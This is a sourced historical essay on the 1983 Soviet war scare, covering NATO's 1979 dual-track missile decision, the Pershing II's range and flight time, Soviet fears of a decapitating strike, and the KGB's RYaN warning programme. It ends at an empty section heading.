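# The 1983 war scare: Able Archer, Soviet fear of a first strike, and the risks of arming while negotiating

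## NATO's 1979 decision and the confrontation of the early 1980s

The 1983 war scare was a period of Soviet alarm about a possible Western nuclear attack, lasting from roughly 1981 to 1984. Its most famous episode came in November 1983, when the American-led NATO alliance rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83 and parts of the Soviet air force went on alert. Historians still dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a monograph for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, judged the fears genuine, if exaggerated. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues from the archives of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise was cover for a real attack.

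In 1979, NATO decided to deploy missiles and at the same time offered to negotiate over them. One of the most bitter disputes of autumn 1983 was over these missiles.

### The SS-20 and the German worry

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a ballistic missile with a range of some 5,000 kilometres. Older Soviet missiles could already reach Western Europe, but the SS-20 was more accurate, and it travelled by road, which made it hard to find. One version, according to CSIS's *RSD-10 Pioneer (SS-20)*, carried three 150-kiloton warheads, each about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. NATO had no land-based missile in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union.

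An SS-20 could destroy Hamburg but could not reach Chicago. West Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own and relied on an American promise to use them in its defence. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had matched the United States in intercontinental missiles, so an American president who retaliated for an attack on Hamburg would put Chicago at risk. Diplomats called the link between the American strategic arsenal and the defence of Europe "coupling", and the West German government feared that it was weakening.

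Chancellor Helmut Schmidt raised the matter publicly in October 1977. His allies needed persuading, according to the American records in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009), edited for the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. In October 1978 British diplomats told the State Department that the Germans had "overreacted". A week later an American official suggested to a West German delegation that only perceptions had changed, and Walter Stützle of the defence ministry replied that "reality was changed". His colleague Klaus Blech said that West Germany "had to be strong enough to beat Russians, but weaker than Luxembourg".

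Soviet motives are harder to document. Arva Floyd, a State Department analyst, argued in August 1979 that Soviet planners saw the SS-20 as a backup that would destroy NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe if a conventional air offensive failed to do so. A Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, later claimed that the missile let Moscow "hold all of Europe hostage", though Burr suspects he was exaggerating after the fact. Danilevich also conceded that "we did not anticipate some of the consequences".

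### The two tracks

NATO's foreign and defence ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979 and adopted the dual-track decision. The first track was to build and deploy 572 single-warhead American missiles: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets that fly low to their targets. The second was to offer Moscow talks on limiting such missiles on both sides. Deployment would not begin until late 1983, which left about four years for negotiation.

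In its communiqué that day, NATO (1979) justified arming by citing a "gap in the spectrum" of possible nuclear responses. The alliance had short-range weapons for the battlefield and the American intercontinental force, but Moscow might come to doubt that anyone would escalate directly from one to the other. American missiles that could hit Soviet soil from Western Europe would provide an option between the two.

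NATO used the same reasoning to settle on 572 missiles. The High Level Group, the committee of alliance officials that drew up the plan, thought a "token build-up" too weak to impress anyone. Yet it deliberately kept the number far below the 3,900 warheads it expected the Soviets to have by the mid-1980s. Raymond Garthoff, a historian whom Burr cites, explains that a European force equal to the Soviet one might have implied that a nuclear war could be confined to Europe, without involving the American strategic arsenal. West Germany also refused to be the only continental host, so the plan spread the cruise missiles across several countries.

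A State Department paper of August 1978 warned that deploying the missiles without an arms control offer would damage relations with Moscow, and noted that Bonn needed the offer as "cover" for supporting the deployment. The ministers proposed American-Soviet talks that would begin with land-based missiles and aim for equal, verifiable ceilings. The proposal excluded British and French weapons, which annoyed the Soviets. NATO also promised to withdraw 1,000 American warheads from Europe, an easy concession because the Pentagon had wanted to remove the obsolete ones for years.

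NATO presented deployment and negotiation as complementary, and in part they were. Without missiles in prospect the alliance had little to trade, and the High Level Group expected the deployment plan to give Moscow "the necessary incentive" to bargain seriously. Burr calls that assessment incorrect, although the two governments did abolish the missiles by treaty in 1987. But the two rationales for the missiles conflicted. If NATO needed them to restore coupling, it needed them whatever the Soviet Union did with its SS-20s, whereas if they were bargaining chips, a large enough Soviet concession would make them unnecessary. The Dutch representative wanted the second rationale in writing and spoke of a "zero deployment" option. The British feared that arms control would become an excuse not to deploy. The communiqué used wording that both sides could accept, which was that NATO would examine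 its requirements "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations". This hedge left open how much success in the talks would stop the missiles.

### How a nuclear war might start

A few terms of nuclear strategy recur in every account of 1983, and writers often blur them.

A *first strike* is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the opponent's forces before the opponent can use them, such as a surprise Soviet attack on American missile silos and bomber bases. A *decapitating strike* is a first strike aimed at leaders and command posts, so that nobody is left to order retaliation. In theory, a few warheads on the Kremlin and the General Staff's bunkers might prevent Soviet retaliation even if most Soviet missiles were still intact in their silos.

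*Preemption* means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. For example, a marshal who is convinced that NATO will launch on Thursday fires on Wednesday. A state launches a *preventive attack* when it does not believe an enemy attack is imminent but expects the balance of power to worsen and prefers to fight now. Soviet leaders would have done this if they had foreseen hopeless inferiority by 1990 and gone to war in 1983 to avoid it.

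*Launch on warning* means firing after the enemy has launched, or seems to have, but before its warheads land. If satellites reported missiles rising from Montana, for example, Soviet crews would launch theirs before the American warheads arrived. A faulty satellite could therefore trigger a launch when there was no attack. A CIA study that the National Security Archive (2025) published attributes a launch-on-warning doctrine to the Soviet Union, together with "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". The study drew on Warsaw Pact military writings, so it is better evidence of what planners prescribed than of what the Politburo would have ordered.

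In a *security dilemma*, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Garthoff sees the missile dispute as an example, in which Moscow modernised an ageing force, Bonn saw a new threat, NATO answered with 572 missiles, and Moscow saw a new threat in turn. *Crisis instability* exists when each side would gain by striking first if it thought war was coming. For example, two countries that keep all their bombers on a few open airfields may not want war, but both know that whoever attacks first can destroy the other's air force on the ground. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* argues that mutual assured destruction, the certainty that either side could retaliate devastatingly, removed the incentive to strike first in the 1970s, and that American doctrine brought it back in the early 1980s.

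### From 1981 to the end of 1983

Détente, the relaxation of the 1970s, was failing before Ronald Reagan took office. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan within weeks of the Brussels meeting, and some in Moscow, Burr reports, regarded the NATO decision as the "last drop" that left them nothing to lose by invading. The main events after that were these:

- **January 1981.** Reagan became president. He accelerated a military build-up that had started under Jimmy Carter and that Fischer describes as the largest in American peacetime history.
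- **May 1981.** Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He announced RYaN, an intelligence programme to detect the preparations.
- **August–September 1981.** A fleet of 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships slipped undetected through the waters between Greenland and Scotland. Four of them went on to the Barents Sea, off the Soviet Union's northern coast.
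- **October 1981.** A presidential directive set the goal of prevailing in a nuclear war lasting up to 180 days.
- **30 November 1981.** American and Soviet negotiators opened talks on the European missiles in Geneva.
- **November 1982.** Leonid Brezhnev died and Andropov succeeded him as General Secretary.
- **8 March 1983.** Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech to evangelical Christians in Florida.
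- **23 March 1983.** Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against missiles. Andropov accused him four days later of looking for ways to win a nuclear war. A shield too leaky to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.
- **April–May 1983.** Forty American ships exercised in the north-west Pacific, at one point within 720 kilometres of the Kamchatka peninsula.
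- **1 September 1983.** A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard.
- **22 October 1983.** Reagan decided to invade Grenada, where a communist-led coup had overthrown and killed the prime minister. The invasion led many in the East, Miles writes, to question what they had assumed about American restraint.
- **2–11 November 1983.** NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise, meaning one for headquarters and communications with few or no troops in the field. The dates are those of a British intelligence report.
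- **Late November 1983.** The Bundestag, the West German parliament, approved the deployment, the first missiles arrived, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks.

The documents show a less steady move towards war than the list of events suggests. In July 1981, two months after his speech to the KGB, Andropov told the East German security chief Erich Mielke that Washington was preparing for a war but was "not willing to start" one. Miles takes this to be Andropov's considered view. At Brezhnev's funeral, Andropov asked Vice President George Bush for a businesslike dialogue.

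### The memory of June 1941

Soviet commanders judged all this with the German invasion of 22 June 1941 in mind. Germany had achieved almost complete surprise and inflicted what Fischer calls the worst military disaster in Russian history. One study that Fischer cites counts more than 80 signs and warnings of the invasion, but Stalin assumed that Hitler would send an ultimatum first and would not fight on two fronts. Germany also gave him a false explanation for the troops on his border, claiming that they were preparing to invade Britain and were there to keep a safe distance from British bombers.

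He also distrusted his spies, whom an enemy could feed with lies, and wanted indicators that no enemy could fake. An indicator, in this trade, is an observable event that a warning system counts as a sign of preparation for war. Soviet military intelligence accordingly watched the price of mutton in occupied Europe. An army bound for Russia would need sheepskin coats, the argument went, and the slaughter would flood the market with cheap meat. Hitler expected to win by the autumn and did not prepare for winter. (Fischer takes the story from Viktor Suvorov, a Soviet defector whose history of the war is contentious, so it may have improved in the telling.)

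The Soviet leaders of 1983 had lived through the German invasion of 1941 as young adults. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, later Chief of the General Staff, summed up Soviet doctrine for the diplomat Anatoly Dobrynin as "1941 shall not be repeated". Fischer infers that this memory pushed Soviet intelligence towards worst-case readings. This is plausible, though he allows that officials also used the slogan to get their way with the leadership.

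When the main fear is missing an attack, false alarms seem acceptable. They did little harm to an army in 1941, or at least harm it could survive, because troops sent to the border could come back. But a state that plans to fire before the enemy does cannot recall its missiles, and the KGB estimated that the Pershing II would need only four to six minutes to arrive.

### The price of the arming track

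NATO's planners considered how Moscow would react. The main American study, of August 1978, warned that deployment alone could bring a "serious general down-turn in East-West relations", which was a large part of the case for adding talks. Burr notes that the study's intelligence section treated Soviet counter-moves narrowly and ignored how the missiles would affect the wider relationship with Moscow. A year later Floyd wrote that the Soviet leadership saw the plan as both a political and a military threat. Brezhnev said as much in public in October 1979, when he offered to cut his medium-range forces if NATO deployed nothing new. Denmark proposed a six-month delay and found no support. The Dutch wanted to build the missiles first and decide on deployment after giving the talks a chance, but the White House representative called that unworkable.

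These were warnings about détente and an arms race. None of the objections that Burr records concerned a false alarm in Moscow, although much of the file was still secret when he published it. The High Level Group even counted the Pershing II's ability to hit "time-urgent targets" as an advantage. Burr explains that the group meant Soviet missile sites. A Soviet planner could hardly read that as anything but a capacity to strike first. How much danger did the arming track add, and could those who chose it see that danger?

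## The Pershing II missile and the fear of a decapitating strike

Soviet planners wrote about a decapitating strike because of the 108 Pershing IIs among the 572 missiles in NATO's 1979 plan. The rest were cruise missiles, which were hard to see on radar but flew at about the speed of an airliner and would have needed more than two hours to reach Moscow. A Pershing II could cover nearly the same distance in ten minutes and destroy a bunker.

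### What the missile could do

The US Army already had an older Pershing missile in West Germany, which could hit Eastern Europe but not the Soviet Union. The contractor Martin Marietta began work on a replacement in 1974, according to CSIS's *Pershing 2*. That was two years before the Soviet Union deployed its first SS-20, so the replacement did not begin as a response to the SS-20.

The new version's warhead corrected its course as it fell, using radar to compare the ground below with a stored map of the target area. Half of all shots would land within 30 metres of the aiming point. Against a buried target, accuracy matters more than explosive power, because close to a nuclear explosion the blast pressure falls roughly with the cube of the distance. Halving the miss distance therefore does about as much as multiplying the yield by eight. This allowed the Army to use a fairly small warhead,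 adjustable from 5 to 80 kilotons, and still threaten hardened sites.

American designers had also planned a warhead that would burrow into the earth before exploding, so that far more of the shock would reach a bunker. They abandoned the plan before deployment, but Warsaw Pact planners still believed the Pershing II had such a warhead, according to the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986), a top-secret study of Eastern bloc military writings and exercises.

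The missile also travelled by road, and in a war its crews would have driven to secluded launch sites, fired and moved on. Mobility is usually considered stabilising, because a force that can survive an attack has less need to shoot first. But with NATO's new missiles spread from England to Sicily, Warsaw Pact planners expected great difficulty in spotting launch preparations or destroying the missiles beforehand.

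### Could it reach Moscow?

American officials gave the Pershing II's range as about 1,800 kilometres. CSIS gives 1,700 kilometres, and the Los Angeles Times, in *The Washington Summit*, gave 1,100 miles (1,770 kilometres). The newspaper placed the missiles at Neu-Ulm, Heilbronn and Schwäbisch Gmünd, all in southern West Germany. The great-circle distance from each town to Moscow is between 2,030 and 2,040 kilometres, so a missile with the official range would have fallen more than 200 kilometres short of the capital.

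Soviet planners assumed that the Pershing II had a range of 2,500 kilometres, which would have put Moscow well within reach. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret review for the White House, concluded that the missile could not have reached Moscow from its planned sites. The Nuclear Museum, a history museum in the United States, also calls the Soviet belief mistaken.

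The Soviet belief that the Pershing II could reach Moscow was reasonable, even if it was mistaken. In the CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982), the head of the agency's arms control staff told the acting director that the contractor had originally claimed a potential range of 2,500 kilometres, and that the Soviets knew this. The launchers could also move from their bases. Hamburg is about 1,780 kilometres from Moscow, so a crew that drove to the north of West Germany would have had Moscow at the very edge of the missile's official range. There is no sign that the Army planned this. But a Soviet officer responsible for Moscow's safety had little reason to prefer the Pentagon's figure to the contractor's, because overestimating the range would cause only some unnecessary worry, while underestimating it might lead to the loss of the government.

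Even with a range of 1,800 kilometres, the missile could hit Minsk and Kiev. According to the CIA memorandum, Soviet planners had been able to hope for twenty years that a nuclear war in Europe would stay in Germany and Poland, but with Pershing II in place, an exchange beyond the battlefield would probably involve Soviet territory "right away".

### How long it would take

A rough estimate needs only school physics. Imagine that a missile gets all its speed at the moment of launch and then coasts over a flat Earth with no air. It goes farthest when it leaves at 45 degrees. At that angle, a missile with launch speed *v* travels a distance *R = v²/g*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and it stays aloft for *√2 × v/g* seconds. Eliminating *v* gives the flight time:

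*T = √(2R/g)*

For 1,800 kilometres this is the square root of 3,600,000 divided by 9.8, or 606 seconds, which is just over ten minutes.

| Path | Distance | Estimated flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Neu-Ulm to the nearest Soviet territory | 900 km | 7 minutes |
| Official maximum range | 1,800 km | 10 minutes |
| Neu-Ulm to Moscow | 2,040 km | 11 minutes |
| Maximum range in Soviet assumptions | 2,500 km | 12 minutes |

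The formula's simplifications matter little at this range. A real missile burns fuel for a minute or more before it coasts, and the air slows the warhead at the end. Correcting for the Earth's curvature and the weakening of gravity with height adds about one minute to the 1,800-kilometre flight. The formula is much less accurate at intercontinental distances. It gives 24 minutes for 10,000 kilometres, while a calculation for a round Earth gives about 32, which is why the usual figure for an intercontinental missile is half an hour.

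Many accounts give the Pershing II a much shorter flight time. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* (2015), for instance, puts it at 5 to 6 minutes to Moscow. On the Soviet side, a participant at a Moscow institute's conference had used the same figure in January 1983, and the KGB estimated four to six minutes. By the formula above, though, a missile travels only 440 to 640 kilometres in 5 to 6 minutes, and no Soviet territory is that close to the bases.

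A missile can arrive sooner on a flatter path, but it can't fly as far. A Pershing II that could barely fly 1,800 kilometres had no range to spare, but one that could fly 2,500 kilometres could have reached Moscow on a low path in a little under eight minutes, by the same flat-Earth arithmetic. According to the CIA study, Warsaw Pact military writings put the flight at seven to eight minutes. The match may be coincidence, but it at least shows that the officers who wrote those papers had a consistent picture of a missile with a long range and a flight of under eight minutes. The figure of 5 to 6 minutes to Moscow is too short even for the missile they imagined.

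Warning time is shorter than flight time because a launch must first be detected. Until the early 1980s, Soviet radars could give about 13 minutes' warning of intercontinental missiles and between 5 and 15 minutes' warning of missiles from submarines. Moscow spent heavily on long-range radars, finished in 1981, and on satellites that watched all the American missile fields by 1983. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, these systems raised the warning time to about 30 minutes for intercontinental missiles and a little over 15 minutes for missiles from submarines. By Soviet calculations, the Pershing II cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about 8 minutes, less than the 13 minutes the old radars had given against intercontinental missiles.

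For years, American submarines had been able to strike with little warning, but their missiles in 1983 were still too inaccurate to be relied on against deep bunkers. The Pershing II combined a short flight with the accuracy to kill Soviet leaders in their shelters. The CIA's 1982 memorandum suggested that Soviet diplomats complained in public about range and flight time partly to hide their worry about accuracy. They stressed range most because ordinary people grasped it easily.

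### What Soviet leaders had to do in eight minutes

Warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. The Board described a Soviet system in which no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. If missiles were on their way, the following had to happen before they landed:

1. Officers at the warning centres had to decide whether the attack was real.
2. They had to reach the General Secretary and the defence minister. If time was very short, the General Secretary alone could order a launch.
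3. The leaders had to confer and agree on a response, probably while hurrying to an underground command post.
4. They had to send the General Staff their orders and release the codes that unlocked the missiles.
5. Communications networks had to carry the order to the crews, who then had to fire.

In exercises, crews launched some silo-based missiles within three minutes of receiving the order, but they knew that an order was coming. If crews did as well in a real attack, an eight-minute warning left five minutes for everything else, including the decision to launch. Yuri Andropov, the General Secretary, suffered kidney failure in late September 1983 and missed the celebrations of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, Chief of the General Staff, hinted in print more than once that ageing and sick leaders might not be up to the task.

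Such centralisation sensibly guards against a rogue officer, but it makes decapitation attractive. The Board wrote that if the few men with authority died or hesitated, the Soviet strategic arsenal would probably "sit by, helpless". That arsenal included some 4,500 warheads on silo-based missiles, far more than 108 Pershing IIs could have destroyed.

### How Soviet officials read the missile

In a 1993 article quoted by Miles, Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded Soviet missile defences, described the American missiles as a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". The phrase is good evidence of how the weapon looked to the officer who would have had to stop it, although he was writing ten years later and someone in his job was unlikely to play down the danger.

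Better evidence comes from the time. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and later defected, told Western intelligence what headquarters was telling its staff. In a February 1983 directive to the KGB's offices in NATO countries, Moscow singled out the Pershing II and warned that the time in which the Soviet Union could prepare to retaliate would be "considerably curtailed" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). From Gordievsky's reports and other sources, the Board concluded that key Soviet leaders genuinely believed Washington was seeking a superiority that might tempt it into a sudden nuclear attack. His testimony is stronger evidence of what the KGB told its officers than of what the Politburo privately thought.

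Soviet analysts considered the Pershing II alongside other new American weapons. In the late 1970s the United States announced the MX, a new intercontinental missile, and the Trident D-5, a new submarine missile, both accurate enough to destroy missile silos. Retaliating against cities did not require such accuracy, so Soviet analysts inferred that Washington wanted the ability to strike first. They feared that Pershing IIs would kill the leadership, MX and D-5 warheads would then destroy the silos, and Reagan's proposed missile shield would intercept any missiles that survived. In its 1982 memorandum, before Reagan announced the shield, the CIA had warned that Moscow might connect the Pershing II with the MX and with a targeting directive that President Carter had signed in 1980, and "conjure a vision" of a crippling first strike.

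None of these weapons was in service when Able Archer 83 ended on 11 November 1983. The MX entered service in 1986 and the D-5 in 1990, and the United States never built the shield that Reagan described. The Pershing II was the closest to entering service. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Force Modernization and Soviet-West German Relations*, a thesis by the American naval officer Turrentine, dates the start of its deployment to November 1983. According to CSIS, the first units received their missiles in December, and the Army did not certify the whole force as fully operational until December 1985.

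If NATO had attacked under cover of the exercise, it would have done so without the Pershing II, the one missile that could reach deep into the western Soviet Union in ten minutes and break open a bunker there. The National Security Archive (2018) finds no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch in response to Able Archer, but argues that the arrival of both sides' intermediate-range missiles made war through miscalculation more likely. During those ten days, however, any miscalculation about the American missiles would have concerned weapons that Moscow was still expecting. A weapon that is about to arrive can frighten people, but it mainly gives them a reason for a preventive attack, and no evidence has come to light that Soviet leaders considered one over the Pershing II.

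According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Andropov feared the West's ability to launch a decapitating strike and suspected that it was willing to launch one. But he did not always speak as if he expected an attack. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke that the Americans were not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them. They wanted superiority, he said, so as to "check us and then declare checkmate against us without starting a war".

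On this view the Pershing II was an instrument of blackmail. An American president who could kill the Soviet leadership in ten minutes could press his demands over Poland or Afghanistan without firing, and Moscow would have to give way. Andropov would have had good reason to oppose the deployment by every means short of war, but no reason to stand ready to launch in case an exercise turned out to be a real attack. He was speaking privately to an ally, which makes the remark more credible than a speech. But it comes from a single conversation, held two months after his alarming speech to the KGB and more than two years before the missiles arrived. He may have feared both blackmail and a first strike, or his view may have changed from month to month.

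Soviet officials also had an obvious motive to exaggerate, because Moscow was trying to turn Western European voters against the missiles and frightening them was the most promising method. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Warsaw Pact commander, wrote in *Pravda* that the deployment could create an "irresistible temptation" in Washington. The National Security Archive has published the record of a June 1983 meeting between Andropov and the American diplomat Averell Harriman, and some of the documents released with it suggest that certain Soviet leaders were "rattling their pots and pans" to stop the missiles. Public statements like Kulikov's therefore prove little about what the Soviets feared, and what their officers wrote for one another is better evidence.

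### An added incentive to preempt

The CIA's 1986 study drew on such writings. The National Security Archive (2025) published the study in November 2025, in a collection released to protest the State Department's deletion of other records on the war scare.

Soviet doctrine favoured preemption because of a belief that the first massed nuclear strike would bring a decisive and perhaps war-winning advantage. Commanders also rehearsed it. The CIA studied more than 100 Warsaw Pact exercises between 1970 and 1985 that included nuclear use in Europe. NATO fired first in about 55 per cent of them and the Pact in about 25 per cent, in many cases to preempt a NATO strike that it thought imminent.

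According to an appendix on NATO's new missiles, Pact planners knew that these could help NATO carry out small, selective strikes, the use NATO emphasised, but they concentrated on the possibility of a massive disarming blow. In their worst case, Pershing IIs would kill the Soviet leaders before they could reach their deep shelters, while other missiles and aircraft struck forces from the front line back into the Soviet Union. The CIA concluded that the Pact saw NATO's improved forces as "an additional incentive to launch a preemptive massed nuclear strike" once it judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

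The Archive's summary attributes this incentive to the Pershing II, but the study itself attributes it to the improvement in NATO's theatre forces as a whole, including cruise missiles. The Archive also presents the study as evidence of a launch-on-warning doctrine, but the passage it quotes concerns preemption.

The condition in the CIA's sentence matters because Pact planners thought an early, massive NATO strike unlikely, and no major Pact exercise in the European theatre had simulated one for seven years. They expected NATO to turn to nuclear weapons when it was losing a conventional war, most probably as Pact troops broke through near the Weser or tried to cross the Rhine. The added incentive would therefore have applied mainly in a war already under way. It would have applied during a peacetime exercise only if Soviet officers had first concluded that they were not watching an exercise,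 and the study does not show that they did.

There is some reason to worry about the Soviets' judgement. The CIA thought that they lacked confidence in their ability to detect NATO's preparations, and that they often assumed the alliance worked the way they did. For example, they assumed that Washington controlled the British and French nuclear forces. The danger posed by the new missiles gave the Soviets a reason to strike first, but the missiles were also very hard to find, and a preemptive strike that missed thirty Pershing IIs would not have saved the Kremlin.

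### Firing sooner, or making sure of firing later

The Soviet Union responded in part by shortening the time its forces needed to launch. In 1980 submarines on duty had to be able to fire within four hours of an order, and by the middle of the decade they could fire within 20 minutes. Bomber crews trained to take off on warning of an attack. In January 1983 the military added a readiness condition called "Surprise Enemy Attack Using Weapons of Mass Destruction in Progress", under which units would disperse, take shelter and prepare to launch.

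These steps made launch on warning more practical. The Pershing II cannot have caused all of them, since the submarine programme was under way in 1980 and the new satellites watched missile fields in America. Turrentine judged that Moscow's retaliation for the deployment was only modernisation already in progress. Launch on warning was also not a good answer to the Pershing II. It can work when an attack takes half an hour, but with eight minutes, of which the crews might use three, the leaders would have had to decide almost as soon as they heard of the attack.

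The Soviet Union also sought to ensure that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. Soviet engineers had been working since the 1970s on Perimeter, a back-up command system that Western writers call the Dead Hand. As former Soviet officers described it after the Cold War, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the General Staff was lost, a small duty crew in a deep bunker would have authority to launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles.

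By the usual account, Perimeter went on duty in early 1985, too late to affect the crisis of autumn 1983. A leader who trusted it would be under less pressure to launch on warning, because he could wait to see whether an attack was real and still be sure of retaliation if it was. To that extent, it made false alarms less dangerous. But Moscow kept it secret, so it could not deter an American president who believed a decapitating strike would work. The Board was evidently unaware of it in 1990, when it described a Soviet arsenal that could do nothing without its leaders.

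Neither measure would have given Andropov more time in 1983. In its directive that February, the KGB reasoned that if radar and satellites could give only a few minutes' notice of a launch, Soviet intelligence had to learn of the decision to attack while the missiles were still in their garrisons. That task fell to case officers in London, Bonn and Washington.

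## Operation RYaN, the KGB's search for signs of attack

Yuri Andropov announced RYaN in May 1981 at a national conference of senior KGB managers. Leonid Brezhnev's presence showed that the conference was important, but RYaN was only one item on the agenda. A KGB officer later summed up the conference for East German colleagues as an order to "allow no surprises", including terrorism, low morale and trouble in the construction industry. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, takes his remark from the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry.

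The idea dated from 1979, when the KGB asked a research institute attached to its foreign intelligence branch to find new ways of getting early warning of a first strike. The heads of the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services met in May 1982 to discuss early warning, and Miles thinks this meeting may have been the programme's official start. Moscow sent instructions to some of its residencies, as the KGB called its offices in foreign capitals, only in February 1983.

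The telegram to London described the search as a "permanent operational assignment" and set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where leaders might shelter or evacuate to, and how much blood the blood banks held. They also had to watch the people who would make a nuclear decision, the buildings where they would make it, and the heads of churches and banks.

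### Gordievsky and his documents

Historians can read that telegram because Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, supplied it. Gordievsky became head of the London residency only on 28 April 1985, as Miles points out, a few months before he defected. Many accounts wrongly give him that post in 1983.

He later published the telegram and other KGB instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. They reproduced only the first page of the Russian original and gave the rest in English, so outsiders could not check most of the translation. Other evidence has since emerged. The KGB's annual report for 1981 mentions new measures against a "possible sudden outbreak of war by the enemy", and the National Security Archive concludes that Soviet documents support his description of RYaN.

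Oleg Gordievsky believed that RYaN began to wind down in mid-1984, but the Stasi files show it growing then. None of the documents he supplied connects RYaN with Able Archer 83. Historians have only his memory for that connection, including his memory of a flash telegram that reached London during the exercise.

### Car parks, blood banks and cattle

The fullest surviving list of signs is the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which Moscow sent to the Stasi the summer after the exercise. It covers political and military affairs, intelligence, civil defence and the economy.

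Political and military signs take up the most space in the KGB's instructions. Officers in Washington had to look for an unusual number of official cars at the White House, former presidents arriving in town, and officials all leaving the same dinner or ball without warning. They also had to check whether large numbers of staff were working at government departments in the evening or on a Sunday. An observer in the street would have had to judge this by the lit windows and, as the KGB suggested, by the number of cars parked outside. Military signs included submarines hurrying out of port, cancelled leave, and crews loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft that did not normally stand on alert.

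The KGB expected that before an attack, Western embassies in Moscow would destroy their papers and Washington would cancel the licences of amateur radio operators. Civil defence signs included a mass campaign for blood donations, especially in suburbs and rural areas, and the closure of large museums, "maybe under the pretext of repair work". Officers also had to watch for any instruction to the US National Archives to protect the most important government documents.

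The economic signs that Soviet intelligence watched for included banks moving their money to Switzerland, the telephone company AT&T moving its headquarters into an underground shelter in New Jersey, and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers and storing the meat. In 1941, it had similarly watched for the slaughter of sheep.

Schaefer and colleagues disagree among themselves about how sensible RYaN was. Jones finds the full list of signs more rational than the extracts Gordievsky published, and notes that the KGB had discovered the aircraft from which an American president would govern during a nuclear war. Fischer calls the approach an anachronism, better suited to an age when armies needed weeks to mobilise. He also suspects that Warsaw Pact officers were projecting their own plans onto NATO. East Germany, for instance, was building bunkers for its leaders while its spies watched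 for Western leaders moving into theirs.

The KGB partly understood the limits of watching for signs of attack. About a third of American nuclear forces were on permanent alert and could fire without visible preparation. Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, reports that Major General Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that a surprise attack would not necessarily produce every sign on the list. Shapkin wanted agents who could learn of a decision to attack, and he treated the list as a fallback where there were none. Two years later the Stasi admitted that it still had no way of learning of an American decision in advance.

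The two services also took years to agree on what to watch. In February 1983 the Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, complained that the criteria were too narrow. Miles dates the final list of 292 indicators to 1986, citing the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work* from that year. Schaefer, an editor of the translated files, dates it to the KGB catalogue of 1984–85, which is also later than Able Archer. In 1986 the East Germans claimed to cover 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77 per cent, "albeit in varying degrees", but nobody knows whether those 226 pointed to war or peace.

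### A score for the balance of power

In its 1990 review, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a computer model managed by a special KGB unit. The Board called it VRYAN, from the Russian for "sudden nuclear missile attack". The model used some 40,000 weighted factors to score Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The Board reported that by 1984 the score was 45 per cent.

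Such a calculation is simple in principle. Analysts pick factors such as warheads, steel output and public morale, and give each a weight. They add up the weighted values for each country and divide one total by the other. But someone has to judge how many tonnes of steel are worth a warhead, and using a computer doesn't make that judgment more reliable.

The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, drawing on the Board's report, dates the program to 1979. There is some independent evidence for a model of this kind. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, reports that Gordievsky described a large computer in the Soviet Defence Ministry that calculated the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the balance of military, economic and political strength. In November 1983, American officials also circulated an article about a Soviet method that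 had "cataloged and computerized" this balance. Jones thinks the article may refer to the computer Gordievsky described. The Board, however, placed its model in the KGB, so there may have been two computers, or a single story that became confused.

Writers often conflate this model with the hunt for full car parks, but the two had different purposes. A score of 45 per cent reflects a slow change in the relative strength of two countries. It could stay at 45 through ten years of peace, and it would be no lower on the day before an attack than on any other day that month. Nor is it a good guide to whether an attack would succeed, because a weak economy would lower the Soviet score without making any silo easier to hit.

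The two tools also gave Moscow different reasons to strike first. An officer's report that NATO was about to launch would have given Soviet leaders a reason to preempt. According to the Board, the computer model was meant to warn when Soviet strength had declined so far that a "preemptive Soviet attack might be justified". Such an attack would have been preventive rather than preemptive, since an American attack need not have been imminent. The Board was describing the program's purpose, and the Politburo had not committed itself to attacking whenever the model produced that warning.

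In October 1983, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that his officers had to judge whether a war could start "in half a year or in a year", although nuclear weapons could be ready for use in less than 24 hours.

### Reports that their authors did not believe

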